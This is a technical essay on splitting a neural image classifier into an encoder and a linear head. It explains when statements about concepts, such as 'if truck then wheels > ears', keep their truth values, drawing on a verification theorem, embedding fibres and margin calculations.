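# Splitting a neural classifier into an encoder and a linear head: when statements about concepts keep their truth values

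## Encoders, heads and concept predicates

A neural image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and computes a score for each class on a fixed list. It does this through a chain of layers, each a fairly simple function of the numbers that the previous layer put out. Anyone can cut such a chain at some point and treat the two pieces as functions in their own right. The first piece, the encoder e, maps an input x to a vector z = e(x), the embedding of x. The second piece, the head h, maps z to the class scores. The whole classifier is then

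f(x) = h(e(x)).

The scores are called logits, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. Many classifiers also pass the logits through a softmax, a function that turns them into probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it never changes the prediction.

The encoder and the head can differ greatly in size. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) analysed a ResNet18, a small member of the family of image networks introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). This ResNet18 sorts photographs into ten classes, including truck, car, ship, cat and frog, and gets 96.73% of the test images right. The photographs come from RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 images that also has labels for 18 attributes, such as wheels and ears.

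The "18" in the name counts the layers with learned weights: one convolution at the start, sixteen in the middle and one fully connected layer at the end (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). Just before the last layer, the network has a 7 × 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position. It averages each of the 512 over the grid to get the embedding z. The head is the fully connected layer. It is a linear head, meaning that it computes Wz + b, where W is a 10 × 512 table of weights and b is a list of ten constants. The logit of class k is therefore wₖ·z + bₖ, where wₖ is the k-th row of W.

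PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* gives 11,689,512 parameters for the standard ResNet18, which has 1,000 output classes. The last layer, which is the head, has 513,000 of them. With ten output classes, the head has 5,130 parameters and the encoder still has 11,176,512, so the head has less than a two-thousandth of the network's parameters.

With a linear head, class i scores higher than class j when (wᵢ − wⱼ)·z + (bᵢ − bⱼ) > 0. The classifier therefore predicts truck exactly when nine such linear inequalities hold, one for each other class. All the difficult processing needed to recognise a truck in a photograph happens in the encoder, which computes z.

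### Where to cut the network

The equation f(x) = h(e(x)) doesn't specify where the encoder ends. The network can be cut at any point, as long as the encoder's output includes everything the later layers use. In a ResNet, a cut between residual blocks meets this condition. A cut inside a block fails if it leaves out the shortcut, which carries the block's input around the convolutions and adds it back at the end.

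The choice greatly affects the sizes. For the ten-class ResNet18, the embedding sizes below follow from the architecture of He and colleagues, and the parameter counts follow from PyTorch's code.

| Cut after | Shape of the embedding | Numbers in it | Parameters in the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| first residual group | 56 × 56 × 64 | 200,704 | 11,024,138 |
| second residual group | 28 × 28 × 128 | 100,352 | 10,498,570 |
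| third residual group | 14 × 14 × 256 | 50,176 | 8,398,858 |
| fourth residual group | 7 × 7 × 512 | 25,088 | 5,130 |
| average pooling | 512 | 512 | 5,130 |

Moving the fourth residual group into the head increases the head's size from about five thousand parameters to 8.4 million. It also makes the head nonlinear, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to prove things about it. The head in the fourth row is still linear, because averaging is a linear operation, but its input vector is 49 times as long. Mangal and colleagues note that their reduction of the network to its head is valid for any cut. They use the last cut because a solver then has to handle the head, and a single linear layer gives the solver linear constraints.

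Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, split the same ResNet18 at two different points. They damaged some weights in one late residual group and classified the resulting mistakes as encoder errors or head errors by comparison with a second model. With the usual split, the damaged group belongs to the encoder, and they counted 1,183 encoder errors. When they moved the group into the head, the count fell to 438, as expected. However, even with the usual split, they attributed most of the mistakes (3,064) to the undamaged head.

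The second reason for cutting late is that training directly pushes the last embedding, z, to become linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries can separate the classes. This happens because training feeds z to a linear layer and penalises wrong answers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that earlier layers become separable only as a by-product. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the output of one layer at a time, without changing the network. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the probe's error was 94% after the first residual block, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. Early layers are also unwieldy. The first few layers of Inception v3, another image network, output a few million numbers each, and one probe on them can take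 up several gigabytes.

The third reason is that an encoder can be reused. The RIVAL10 classifier is an example, since its encoder was trained on all of ImageNet and only the head was trained further on the ten classes. *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint* (2026) removes the classifier from an ImageNet ResNet-18, freezes the rest, and computes its 512 numbers for images from CelebA, a collection of face photographs. It reduces these to about 32 by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and trains small new networks on the result. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for retinal images, compares frozen encoders by fitting the same kind of linear head to each. Reuse also matters for concepts, because a statement about wheels that depends only on z keeps its truth value for every head that shares the encoder.

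However, the last layer is not always the best one to read from. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a large vision model whose final features still contain the salient objects but have lost information about where things are, so the model does poorly from that layer on tasks such as segmentation. According to the review in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026), middle layers classify better when the network was originally trained on a task other than classification, such as colouring in grey images. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports substantial gains over the final layer across 270 pairs of model and dataset when the best layer, and the best component within it, are chosen with hindsight. A concept that is hard to read from the last embedding may therefore be easy to read from an earlier one, though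 the head is no longer small if the network is split there. The logic of the split stays the same.

### Concepts as directions

To say anything about wheels, one needs a rule that takes z and returns true or false. The usual rule rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent human concepts as directions in their embedding spaces. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, build on it explicitly. Take a vector a in the direction for wheels, the concept vector, and a number β. The linear concept predicate for wheels is then

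a·z + β > 0.

The embeddings that satisfy the linear predicate form a half-space with the flat boundary a·z + β = 0. The vector a points into the side where the predicate is true, and changing β shifts the boundary without rotating it. "Truck scores higher than cat" is an inequality of the same kind, with the difference between two rows of W in place of a. A linear head and a linear predicate therefore both divide the 512-dimensional embedding space with flat boundaries. The statement "if the model predicts truck, wheels are present" means that the region where the model predicts truck lies inside the region where the wheels predicate is true, at least among the embeddings of interest.

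The older way of finding a concept vector uses labelled examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect images that show a concept, such as stripes, along with random images, and run both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Some of their experiments needed only 30 images of a concept, which they found with a search engine. Because even a random set of images yields a vector, they repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its results are consistent.

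Their method, TCAV, then measures how fast the logit of a class rises as the embedding moves in the concept's direction, and reports the fraction of that class's images for which the logit rises. With a linear head, the rate is wₖ·a for every image, so the fraction can only be 0 or 1, and TCAV is more informative at earlier layers. Kim and colleagues also train vectors that separate two concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, instead of separating one concept from random images. The projection of z on such a vector indicates which of the two concepts fits better.

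A concept classifier of this kind is a linear probe whose label is a concept. Researchers have since used probes for much more than Alain and Bengio did. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes their use to rank vision encoders, to recover the board state from inside a network that plays Othello, and to look for a direction that represents falsehood in language models.

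A linear probe can succeed even when a network's features are far from linear in the probed variables. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated data from two hidden coordinates and passed it through networks with random, untrained weights. From a width of about 100 upwards, a linear readout recovered the coordinates almost perfectly, as well as it did from trained networks. The random and trained networks differed only when the features were predicted from the coordinates. A linear prediction explained about 20% of the features' variance in the random networks, compared with 78% in a trained network of width 1,024 and 99% when that network was trained with a strong penalty on large weights.

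So a half-space may separate images with wheels from those without quite accurately, even though most of the variation in z is in directions that the predicate ignores. This doesn't affect whether a·z + β is positive while z is fixed, but it starts to matter when someone changes z.

### Concept vectors from text

The newer way of finding concept vectors needs no labelled images of the concept. It uses CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images with their captions. Within each batch, the training raised the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption and lowered it between mismatched pairs. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖),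 the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. To classify a picture with CLIP, one writes a caption for each class, such as "An image of a truck", encodes the captions, and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the picture's. The caption vectors serve as the rows of W, so the text encoder in effect produces a linear head from a few English phrases. On RIVAL10, Mangal and colleagues measured 98.79% accuracy for this procedure, two points above the ResNet18.

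The same trick works for concepts. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, put a phrase like "red food" into a set of stock captions, encode them all, and take the average as the concept vector. Mangal and colleagues do likewise for wheels, ears and the other RIVAL10 attributes, and then compare concepts in pairs. Their strength predicate "wheels > ears" is true of an image when its embedding z has a higher cosine similarity to the wheels vector p than to the ears vector q. The length of z appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, which leaves

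(p/‖p‖ − q/‖q‖)·z > 0.

This is again a half-space, with β = 0, so its boundary passes through the origin. The length of z cancels because the rule compares two concepts. A rule such as "the similarity to wheels exceeds 0.3" still contains the length of z, and the embeddings that satisfy it form a cone.

In this last formula, z must be a vector in CLIP's space. The ResNet18 embedding also has 512 numbers, but they mean different things, so using CLIP's concept vectors on it requires an alignment map from one space to the other.

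### When another vector takes the place of z

A toy example illustrates how changing the embedding can affect the prediction and a concept predicate separately. Suppose the embedding z consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂. The truck logit is 2z₁, the cat logit is 2z₂ + 1, and the wheels predicate is z₁ − 2 > 0. At z = (3, 1), the logits are 6 and 3, so the prediction is truck, and the wheels predicate is true. At (1.5, 0), the logits are 3 and 1, so the prediction is still truck, but the wheels predicate is false. At (3, 4), the wheels predicate is true, but the prediction is cat because the logits are 6 and 9. The statement "if truck, then wheels" is therefore true at the first point and false at the second. It is vacuously true at the third, since the prediction there is not truck.

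Researchers deliberately replace z with a vector computed from another model's embedding, or edit z to remove a concept. The replacement need not be a vector the encoder could produce. In the ResNet18, the last residual block sets negative numbers to zero before the averaging, so no image has an embedding with a negative entry, but the head can still compute logits for a vector that has one. This raises the question of which statements about the input keep their truth values when another vector replaces z.

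Four papers differ on what the encoder-head split can establish. Mangal and colleagues prove that a predicate computed from the embedding has the same truth value whether one checks it on the whole network or on the head alone. Moayeri and colleagues use another model's embedding in place of the classifier's, through an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) fitted to the two models' embeddings of the same images. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows that predictions do not determine what the embedding represents, because many pairs of encoder and head compute the same classifier. Canizales and colleagues hold that a concept or a set of concepts matters to a prediction only if erasing it from the embedding and rerunning the head changes the outcome.

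## A predicate computed from the embedding survives the split exactly

The theorem that lets Mangal and colleagues check a predicate on the head alone is exact and needs very few assumptions, so it is the strongest argument for the split.

### A language for statements about concepts

Mangal and colleagues first define a small formal language, Con_spec, in which every statement has one exact reading. It has two kinds of atomic statement. The strength predicate >(x, wheels, ears) is true when wheels score higher than ears for input x. The statement predict(x, truck) is true when the model predicts truck for x. "Not", "and" and "or" combine these into longer specifications, and "if A then B" is shorthand for "not A, or B". The statement "if the model predicts truck, wheels are more strongly present than ears" becomes

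predict(x, truck) ⇒ >(x, wheels, ears),

or predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears for short.

Whether a specification is true depends on a classifier f, an input x and a concept map s. The concept map gives every concept c a score s(c, x) for every input. The rules are:

- >(x, a, b) is true when s(a, x) > s(b, x).
- predict(x, c) is true when c is the only class with the largest logit in f(x).
- The connectives have their usual meaning.

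If truck and car tie for the largest logit, predict is false for both. Likewise, "not (wheels > ears)" is weaker than "ears > wheels" because it is also true when the scores are equal. The language places no restriction on s, which could itself be a neural network. In the experiments, the scores are cosine similarities to concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder.

A specification about one photograph is rarely of much interest, so we also choose a set of inputs B, called the scope. The classifier satisfies the specification over B if the specification is true for every x in B. The scope can be all possible inputs, some region of them, or a folder of test images.

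Strength predicates only compare concepts with each other. To state that an image has wheels, Mangal and colleagues define hasCon(x, wheels) as the conjunction of "wheels > c" over all other concepts c. This lets them write specifications such as "if x has metallic and wheels but not ears, the model predicts truck or car". Taken literally, the definition makes this specification vacuously true of every classifier, because having metallic requires metallic > wheels, having wheels requires wheels > metallic, and no image satisfies both. Mangal and colleagues avoid this in practice by comparing a concept only with concepts that are irrelevant to x. The list of irrelevant concepts should then be fixed for each specification. If it varied with the true class of x, hasCon would depend on something other than the concept scores, and the theorem below would no longer apply to it.

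They expect domain experts to supply specifications, but for RIVAL10 they derive the specifications from the attribute labels. An attribute counts as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it. For truck, the relevant attributes are wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text. Pairing these six with the twelve remaining attributes gives 72 predicates that should hold for trucks, including wheels > wings and metallic > tail. Frog has only one relevant attribute, wet, so it has 17 predicates. The ten classes have 522 predicates in total.

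### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that the concept scores depend on x only through its embedding. In symbols, there is a function ŝ on embeddings with

s(c, x) = ŝ(c, e(x)) for every concept c and input x.

Write e(B) for the set of embeddings of the inputs in B. Theorem 1 of Mangal and colleagues is then:

A specification holds for f and s over B if and only if it holds for h and ŝ over e(B).

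The proof starts with atomic statements. For a strength predicate, s(a, x) > s(b, x) is the same inequality as ŝ(a, e(x)) > ŝ(b, e(x)). For predict(x, c), the logits f(x) and h(e(x)) are the same list of numbers, so they have the same largest entry. So every atomic statement has the same truth value at x, computed with f and s, as at e(x), computed with h and ŝ.

The truth value of "not A" depends only on that of A, and the truth values of "A and B" and "A or B" depend only on those of A and B. If A and B each have the same truth value at x as at e(x), then so do all three compounds. By induction on length, every specification has the same truth value at x as at e(x).

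The last case is "for every". Suppose the specification is true for every x in B, and take any z in e(B). By the definition of e(B), z = e(x) for some x in B, so the specification is true at z. Conversely, suppose the specification is true at every z in e(B), and take any x in B. Then e(x) is in e(B), so the specification is true at x.

A specification that holds over B also holds for every input outside B that shares an embedding with some input in B. In the last line of their write-up, Mangal and colleagues equate B with the set of all inputs whose embeddings lie in e(B), although that set can be larger. The slip is harmless because their argument only requires that this set contain B.

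For the two-number embedding from the previous section, the truck logit is 2z₁ and the cat logit is 2z₂ + 1. Let the wheels vector be (1, 0) and the ears vector (0, 1), so that wheels > ears exactly when z₁ > z₂. The first column lists the embeddings of four photographs.

| z | Logits (truck, cat) | Prediction | wheels > ears | truck ⇒ wheels > ears | wheels > ears ⇒ truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
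| (3, 1) | 6, 3 | truck | true | true | true |
| (1.5, 0) | 3, 1 | truck | true | true | true |
| (3, 4) | 6, 9 | cat | false | true | true |
| (1.2, 1) | 2.4, 3 | cat | true | true | false |

The specification truck ⇒ wheels > ears holds for all four photographs. It also holds for every possible embedding, because the model predicts truck only if 2z₁ > 2z₂ + 1, which implies z₁ > z₂. By the theorem, the specification therefore holds for every possible photograph, whatever the encoder does. The converse, wheels > ears ⇒ truck, holds if B contains only the first three photographs and fails once B includes the fourth. Checking the converse over the whole plane would give the wrong answer for the first three photographs, because the equivalence is exact only when the head is checked over e(B) itself.

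The proof uses only one fact about the network, that f(x) = h(e(x)), so h need not be linear. The concept scores need not be linear either, or even meaningful. The theorem would still hold if ŝ(wheels, z) were the seventh entry of z and ŝ(ears, z) were the length of z.

### Which predicates on images can be read from the embedding

So far the concept scores have been defined as functions of z. Often we start with a predicate P on images, such as "a person looking at this picture would see wheels", and want to know whether some predicate Q on embeddings reproduces it, so that P(x) = Q(e(x)) for every x in B.

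The fibre of the encoder over an embedding z is the set of all inputs whose embedding is z. A suitable Q exists if and only if P is constant on the part of each fibre that lies in B, meaning that P has the same truth value for any two inputs in B with the same embedding.

If Q exists and e(x) = e(x′), then P(x) = Q(e(x)) = Q(e(x′)) = P(x′), so P is constant on fibres. Conversely, if P is constant on fibres, then for each z in e(B), let Q(z) be the single value that P takes on the fibre over z. Q can take any value outside e(B), because no image in B has an embedding there.

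Any predicate that passes this test can serve as an atomic statement alongside the strength predicates, and the proof of Theorem 1 still works unchanged. If a predicate fails the test, it has no counterpart on embeddings, and no choice of concept vector, linear or otherwise, can provide one. Sevetlidis applies the same test to a different map, from an encoder and head to the classifier they compute.

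The fibres of a real encoder, the sets of inputs that share an embedding, are enormous. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for a ResNet, has 150,528 brightness values of 8 bits each, so there are 2^1,204,224 such pictures. An embedding of 512 numbers at 32 bits each can take at most 2^16,384 values. On average, at least 2^1,187,840 pictures share each embedding. Nearly all of them look like noise, and we can't tell from this count whether two meaningful photographs ever share an embedding.

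An encoder that maps two neighbouring pixels to their average brightness shows how a predicate can fail to survive the split. The inputs (10, 20) and (15, 15) both have embedding 15, but "the right pixel is brighter" is true of the first and false of the second. A function of the embedding must give both inputs the same value, so it cannot compute this predicate.

The averaging at the end of ResNet18's encoder could cause the same failure. If two pictures produced the same 49 vectors but in different positions on the 7 × 7 grid, their embeddings would be equal, and a predicate such as "the wheels are on the left" could fail the test. The predicate might still pass if the network were cut just before the averaging. In general, an earlier cut splits the fibres into smaller ones, so a predicate that survives at one cut also survives at every earlier cut.

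Exact collisions between meaningful pictures do occur, at least when someone builds them. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) studies the resizing that many vision-language models apply to an image before their first layer. The resizing code uses whole-number weights, so some changes to an image cancel out completely. When bicubic resampling, a common method, halves the image, one such change adds 1, −3, 3 and −1 times a fixed amount to four neighbouring columns of pixels. Repeating this over several rows draws a visible mark that disappears in the smaller image. In one of the paper's pairs, the first picture has three marks and the second has two, and after resizing they are identical bit for bit. "There are three marks" is therefore not constant on the fibres of any map computed from the resized image.

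They built 45 such pairs for three models, and all 45 collided as predicted, while none of 147 control attempts did. On the 18 pairs where they could compare the models' outputs, the outputs were identical. If a statement is true of one picture in a colliding pair and false of the other, a model judging it can do no better than chance on that pair, however long it reasons.

These pairs are artificial. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 20 bicubic set-ups, and the construction works in 17, all of which shrink the image by a whole-number factor. Natural images rarely have a suitable size. When they resized 200 benchmark images to fit, they got 48 colliding pairs, only 8 of which had clearly legible marks. The failure also depends on what counts as the input. The predicate fails if x is the full-size picture, because the resizing is then part of the encoder. If x is the resized picture, the two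 pictures are the same input.

Near-collisions are easier to find among ordinary photographs, but they don't violate the condition. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search through two large image collections for pairs whose cosine similarity is above 0.95 in CLIP's embeddings but below 0.6 in those of a second vision model, DINOv2. A person sees obvious differences between the pictures in such a pair. Their CLIP embeddings still differ slightly, so some Q separates them, but a half-space with a roughly placed boundary may well put both on the same side.

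A predicate can also pass the test trivially. If the 5,000 RIVAL10 test images all have different embeddings, every predicate on that set is constant on fibres, even "the file name ends in 7". The Q that reproduces this predicate is a lookup table, which is useless for any new image. The condition guarantees that a rule exists, but not that anyone can find a simple one.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, met this difficulty in a driving network from Audi. They trained small classifiers on its late layers to recognise properties of the road scene. The classifier for traffic in adjacent lanes did hardly better than chance. They suspect that the network had discarded the information because its task, suggesting the next waypoint, didn't require it. That is plausible, but the failure doesn't prove it, because a better classifier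 might have succeeded and only an exact collision rules out every possible classifier.

### What the theorem removes from the check

Theorem 1 is true by construction, since Mangal and colleagues define the concept scores as functions of the embedding and then prove that the embedding is all one needs. The proof does little more than unfold definitions. The theorem is still useful because it takes the encoder out of the computation once the embedding is given.

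Mangal and colleagues consider two ways to score concepts with CLIP. The first passes the image through CLIP's own image encoder, so a solver that had to cover every image in some region would have to model both the ResNet18 and CLIP's encoder, a large transformer. The second uses an alignment map from the ResNet18's embedding to CLIP's space. The specification then depends on x only through e(x), so the solver does not have to model either image encoder. For wheels > ears, it needs only the small linear head, the affine alignment map with its 262,656 parameters, and two concept vectors. All the constraints are linear, and the solver needed at most a few seconds for each specification.

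The ResNet18's encoder still determines e(B), however. If B is a folder of photographs, computing e(B) requires running the encoder on each one, and running the whole network would be just as easy. The theorem then saves work only when checking many specifications, or many heads, on the same stored embeddings. If B is infinite, e(B) can't be listed, so the usual approach is to check a larger set S that contains it. This preserves only one direction of the equivalence. A specification that holds over S also holds over B, but a counterexample in S may be a vector that no image in B produces.

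Cheng and colleagues had proved this one-way version five years earlier. Their specifications had the form "if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left". A small network reading a late layer detected whether the road bends to the right, so a solver only had to analyze the layers after the cut. They built S from the values seen in training and added a monitor that raises a warning when a value falls outside S. With this setup, they could prove the statement about steering far to the left, but not that the network never suggests going straight on such a road. They suspected a flaw in the network itself.

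The split does not make some familiar properties easier to check. The standard example is robustness, which requires the prediction to stay the same when no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The pixel distance between two pictures is not a function of their embeddings, and Con_spec has no atomic statement for it. One can put the condition into the scope by letting B be the set of all pictures close to a given one, but working out e(B) then requires analysing the encoder.

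### What "wheels" means in a proof

Mangal and colleagues concede that their verification is sound only relative to the concept map. If someone swapped the wheel vector with the ear vector, every proof would remain valid, but the statements proved about wheels would be about ears. The map therefore needs separate evidence that its vectors match their concepts, and this evidence is statistical.

To test this, they measure how often the test images of a class satisfy the predicates chosen for it. The rates for trucks are consistently high, except for predicates that involve text. They then try to verify only predicates that hold on more than 95% of the training images, and would not attempt a proof about a concept that CLIP represents badly.

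This test can catch a bad map, but it groups images by class. A vector that measured how much a picture resembles a truck would therefore pass as "wheels", even if it scored trucks the same whether or not their wheels were visible. RIVAL10 has attribute labels for each image that could reveal such a vector, but Mangal and colleagues use the labels only to choose the predicates.

Cheng and colleagues faced the same problem. Their proofs assume that the small network recognises right-hand bends without error. If it misses some, the proofs don't cover those inputs, and the guarantee is at best statistical, with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability of drawing a missed bend. In Con_spec, a faulty concept score can cause errors on either side of an implication, so a single error rate of this kind would not be enough.

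A valid proof of truck ⇒ wheels > ears shows only that wheels scores higher than ears for every embedding in B that the head classifies as a truck. The head might still compute the truck logit without using the wheels direction, although Mangal and colleagues describe such specifications as formal explanations of the model's decisions. The erasure test of Canizales and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Con_spec, addresses this possibility.

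The predicate's truth value can also fail to match what the picture shows. Hu and colleagues altered the RIVAL10 test images by at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, a change people can hardly see, choosing the alterations to mislead the ResNet18, whose accuracy fell to zero. The share of truck pictures satisfying wheels > tail also shifted, as did the shares for most of the other predicates that ought to hold for trucks, even though the trucks in the pictures had the same wheels as before. Theorem 1 holds for the altered images too, since the whole network and the head still agree on every one, but the "wheels" they agree on is a property of the embedding.

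## Which changes to an embedding preserve predictions and predicates

Theorem 1 covers only the embedding z that the encoder computed. If another vector replaces z, the head receives z + δ, where δ is the difference between the two. The effect on predictions and predicates depends on δ, and for a linear head, the exact conditions for preserving them can be derived in a few lines.

### What each kind of preservation requires

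The logits of the new vector are W(z + δ) + b, which is the old list of logits plus Wδ. The logits therefore stay the same exactly when

Wδ = 0,

which means that wₖ·δ = 0 for every class k. Such a δ is a head-null direction. The condition doesn't involve z, so a head-null δ, or any multiple of it, leaves the logits of every embedding unchanged.

Softmax probabilities are slightly easier to preserve than logits. The ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Lee and Kondor (2026) point out in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. Adding δ to the embedding therefore preserves the probabilities exactly when all entries of Wδ are equal, or equivalently when (wᵢ − wⱼ)·δ = 0 for every pair of classes.

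Keeping only the predicted class is easier still, but the condition now depends on z. If the head predicts class k at z, it also predicts k at z + δ exactly when

(wₖ − wⱼ)·(z + δ) + (bₖ − bⱼ) > 0 for every other class j.

The left side is the logit gap between k and j at the new vector. The gaps may grow or shrink by any amount as long as none reaches zero.

A linear concept predicate is true when its score a·z + β is positive. Changing z to z + δ adds a·δ to the score, so the predicate keeps its truth value at every embedding exactly when a·δ = 0. If a·δ is not zero, an embedding with score −(a·δ)/2 moves to a score of +(a·δ)/2, which flips the predicate. At a particular embedding, the predicate keeps its truth value whenever the score stays on the same side of zero.

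If every atomic statement in a specification keeps its truth value, so does the specification, by the same induction as in the proof of Theorem 1. The converse is false. For example, "if truck, then wheels > ears" stays true when the prediction changes from truck to cat, even though the atomic statement "truck" becomes false.

Li, Wu and Miao (2026), in *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference*, use the top-class condition to determine whether a quadratic αu² + βu + η can replace ReLU in every unit of a network with one hidden layer without changing the predictions on a chosen set of inputs. They replace ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, because homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data only by adding and multiplying. The weights stay fixed, so each input's hidden vector moves by its own δ and the same linear layer computes the new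 logits.

The replacement provably preserves every prediction on the chosen inputs if and only if the logit gap between the original top class and each other class is positive. Each gap is a linear function of α, β and η plus a constant, so the triples (α, β, η) that preserve every prediction form a convex polyhedron, which may be empty. With two classes, each input reduces to a point in the plane. If the decision threshold may move, a suitable quadratic exists exactly when the convex hulls of the two classes' points do not intersect.

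The new hidden values don't have to be close to the old ones. A quadratic can preserve every prediction even if it approximates ReLU badly, and a good approximation can still change the prediction for an input near a boundary. The guarantee covers only the chosen inputs, and many practical sets of inputs have no exact solution. In those cases, Li and colleagues use a quadratic that agrees with the original network on as many inputs as possible.

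Their conditions constrain only the logits, so a concept predicate computed from the hidden vector could change truth value on any of these inputs. Preserving a linear predicate as well would require one more linear inequality in α, β and η for each input.

### A three-dimensional example

Suppose an embedding has three numbers and the class vectors are (1, 0, 0) for truck and (0, 1, 0) for cat. Let the vector for wheels > ears be a = (1, −0.5, 1), with no constants anywhere. The first row of the table is the original embedding, and the other three are replacements.

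| Embedding | Logits (truck, cat) | Prediction | Score of wheels > ears | wheels > ears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0.5) | 2, 1 | truck | 2 | true |
| (2, 1, −3) | 2, 1 | truck | −1.5 | false |
| (4, 3, −0.5) | 4, 3 | truck | 2 | true |
| (1.4, 1.6, 0.5) | 1.4, 1.6 | cat | 1.1 | true |

The move to (2, 1, −3) changes only the third number, which the head doesn't use, so both logits and the model's output stay the same. But the predicate's score falls from 2 to −1.5, which makes "if truck, then wheels > ears" false.

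Moving to (4, 3, −0.5) means adding δ = (2, 2, −1). This raises both logits by 2, so the gap between them and the softmax probabilities (73% truck, 27% cat) stay the same. The predicate's score also stays at 2, because a·δ = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. In the last row, the prediction changes but the predicate does not, which is the reverse of the second row.

### Safe distances

Often the size of δ is known but not its direction, for instance when δ is the error of an approximation. The dot product a·δ is at most ‖a‖‖δ‖ in size, so the predicate keeps its truth value as long as

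‖δ‖ < |a·z + β| / ‖a‖.

The right side is the margin of the predicate at z, which is the distance from z to the flat boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this formula and its extension to many classes. The embeddings that a linear head assigns to class k form a convex polyhedron, so the margin of the prediction is the distance from z to the nearest face. This distance is the smallest value, over all other classes j, of the logit gap between k and j divided by ‖wₖ − wⱼ‖.

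At (2, 1, 0.5), the predicate's margin is 2/1.5 = 4/3, and the prediction's margin is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The replacement (1.4, 1.6, 0.5) is about 0.85 away, which is within the predicate's margin but beyond the prediction's, so the predicate cannot change, but the prediction can, and it does. The replacement (4, 3, −0.5) is 3 away, beyond both margins, and changes neither. A margin guarantees that no shorter move in any direction changes the result, but a much longer move in some directions can also leave it unchanged.

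The smallest margin among a specification's atoms is always a safe distance for the whole specification, but it is often smaller than necessary. "If truck, then wheels > ears" stays true as long as wheels > ears does, whatever the model predicts, so it is safe up to 4/3 rather than just the smallest margin, 0.71. The exact limit is slightly larger because at the closest point where the predicate's score reaches zero, (1.11, 1.44, −0.39), the model predicts cat and the specification is vacuously true. To make the specification false, an embedding must also stay on the truck side, and the nearest such embeddings are just over √17/3 ≈ 1.37 away.

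If each number in the embedding can instead change by at most ε, the predicate keeps its truth value as long as ε is less than |a·z + β| divided by the L1 norm of a (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). In the example, the limit on ε is 2/2.5 = 0.8 for the predicate and 1/2 = 0.5 for the prediction.

None of these distances applies to pixels, because the encoder can turn a tiny change in the picture into a large change in the embedding. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would alter the prediction of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. On average, the change they found was about 0.2% of the length of the photograph's pixel vector.

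### How many directions are free

The ResNet18 of Mangal and colleagues has a 512-dimensional embedding, ten classes and 18 concepts. A direction leaves every class comparison unchanged if (wᵢ − wⱼ)·δ = 0 for all 45 pairs of classes. Nine equations are enough, for example those that compare truck with each of the others, because the difference between any two class vectors is a difference of two of these nine vectors. By the same argument, 17 equations cover all 153 pairs of concepts. Each equation removes at most one dimension, which leaves at least

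512 − 9 − 17 = 486

independent directions that change no class comparison and no linear comparison of concepts. The number would be larger if some of the equations followed from others. Keeping the logits themselves takes a tenth equation for the classes and leaves at least 485.

Mangal and colleagues take their concept vectors from CLIP's space, but the 18 concepts still give 17 equations. An alignment map that sends z to Mz + d turns the comparison of wheels and ears into a linear predicate on the ResNet18's embedding, with the vector Mᵀ(p/‖p‖ − q/‖q‖) and a constant that depends on d.

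The three-dimensional example has one class comparison and one concept comparison, so it has 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 free direction, along (2, 2, −1). In general, one can make any δ harmless by subtracting its projection onto the span of the constraint vectors. Here, those vectors are the nine class differences and 17 concept differences.

The directions that a family of linear probes cannot detect form what Lee and Kondor call the probe-invisible subspace. They collapse this subspace to a point and use what remains as a shared space for transferring probes between models. For the ResNet18, that space has at most 26 dimensions, so all 198 comparisons of classes and concepts depend on at most 26 linear functions of the embedding's 512 numbers.

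If δ points in a random direction, on average 95% of its squared length lies in the free subspace, and the part that can affect the comparisons is typically about 23% as long as δ. For a single predicate, the relevant part is typically only ‖δ‖/√512, less than a twentieth of the worst case that the margin allows for. However, there is no reason to expect the error of a fitted map or a deliberate edit to be random, and either could lie mostly in the 26 dimensions that can affect the comparisons.

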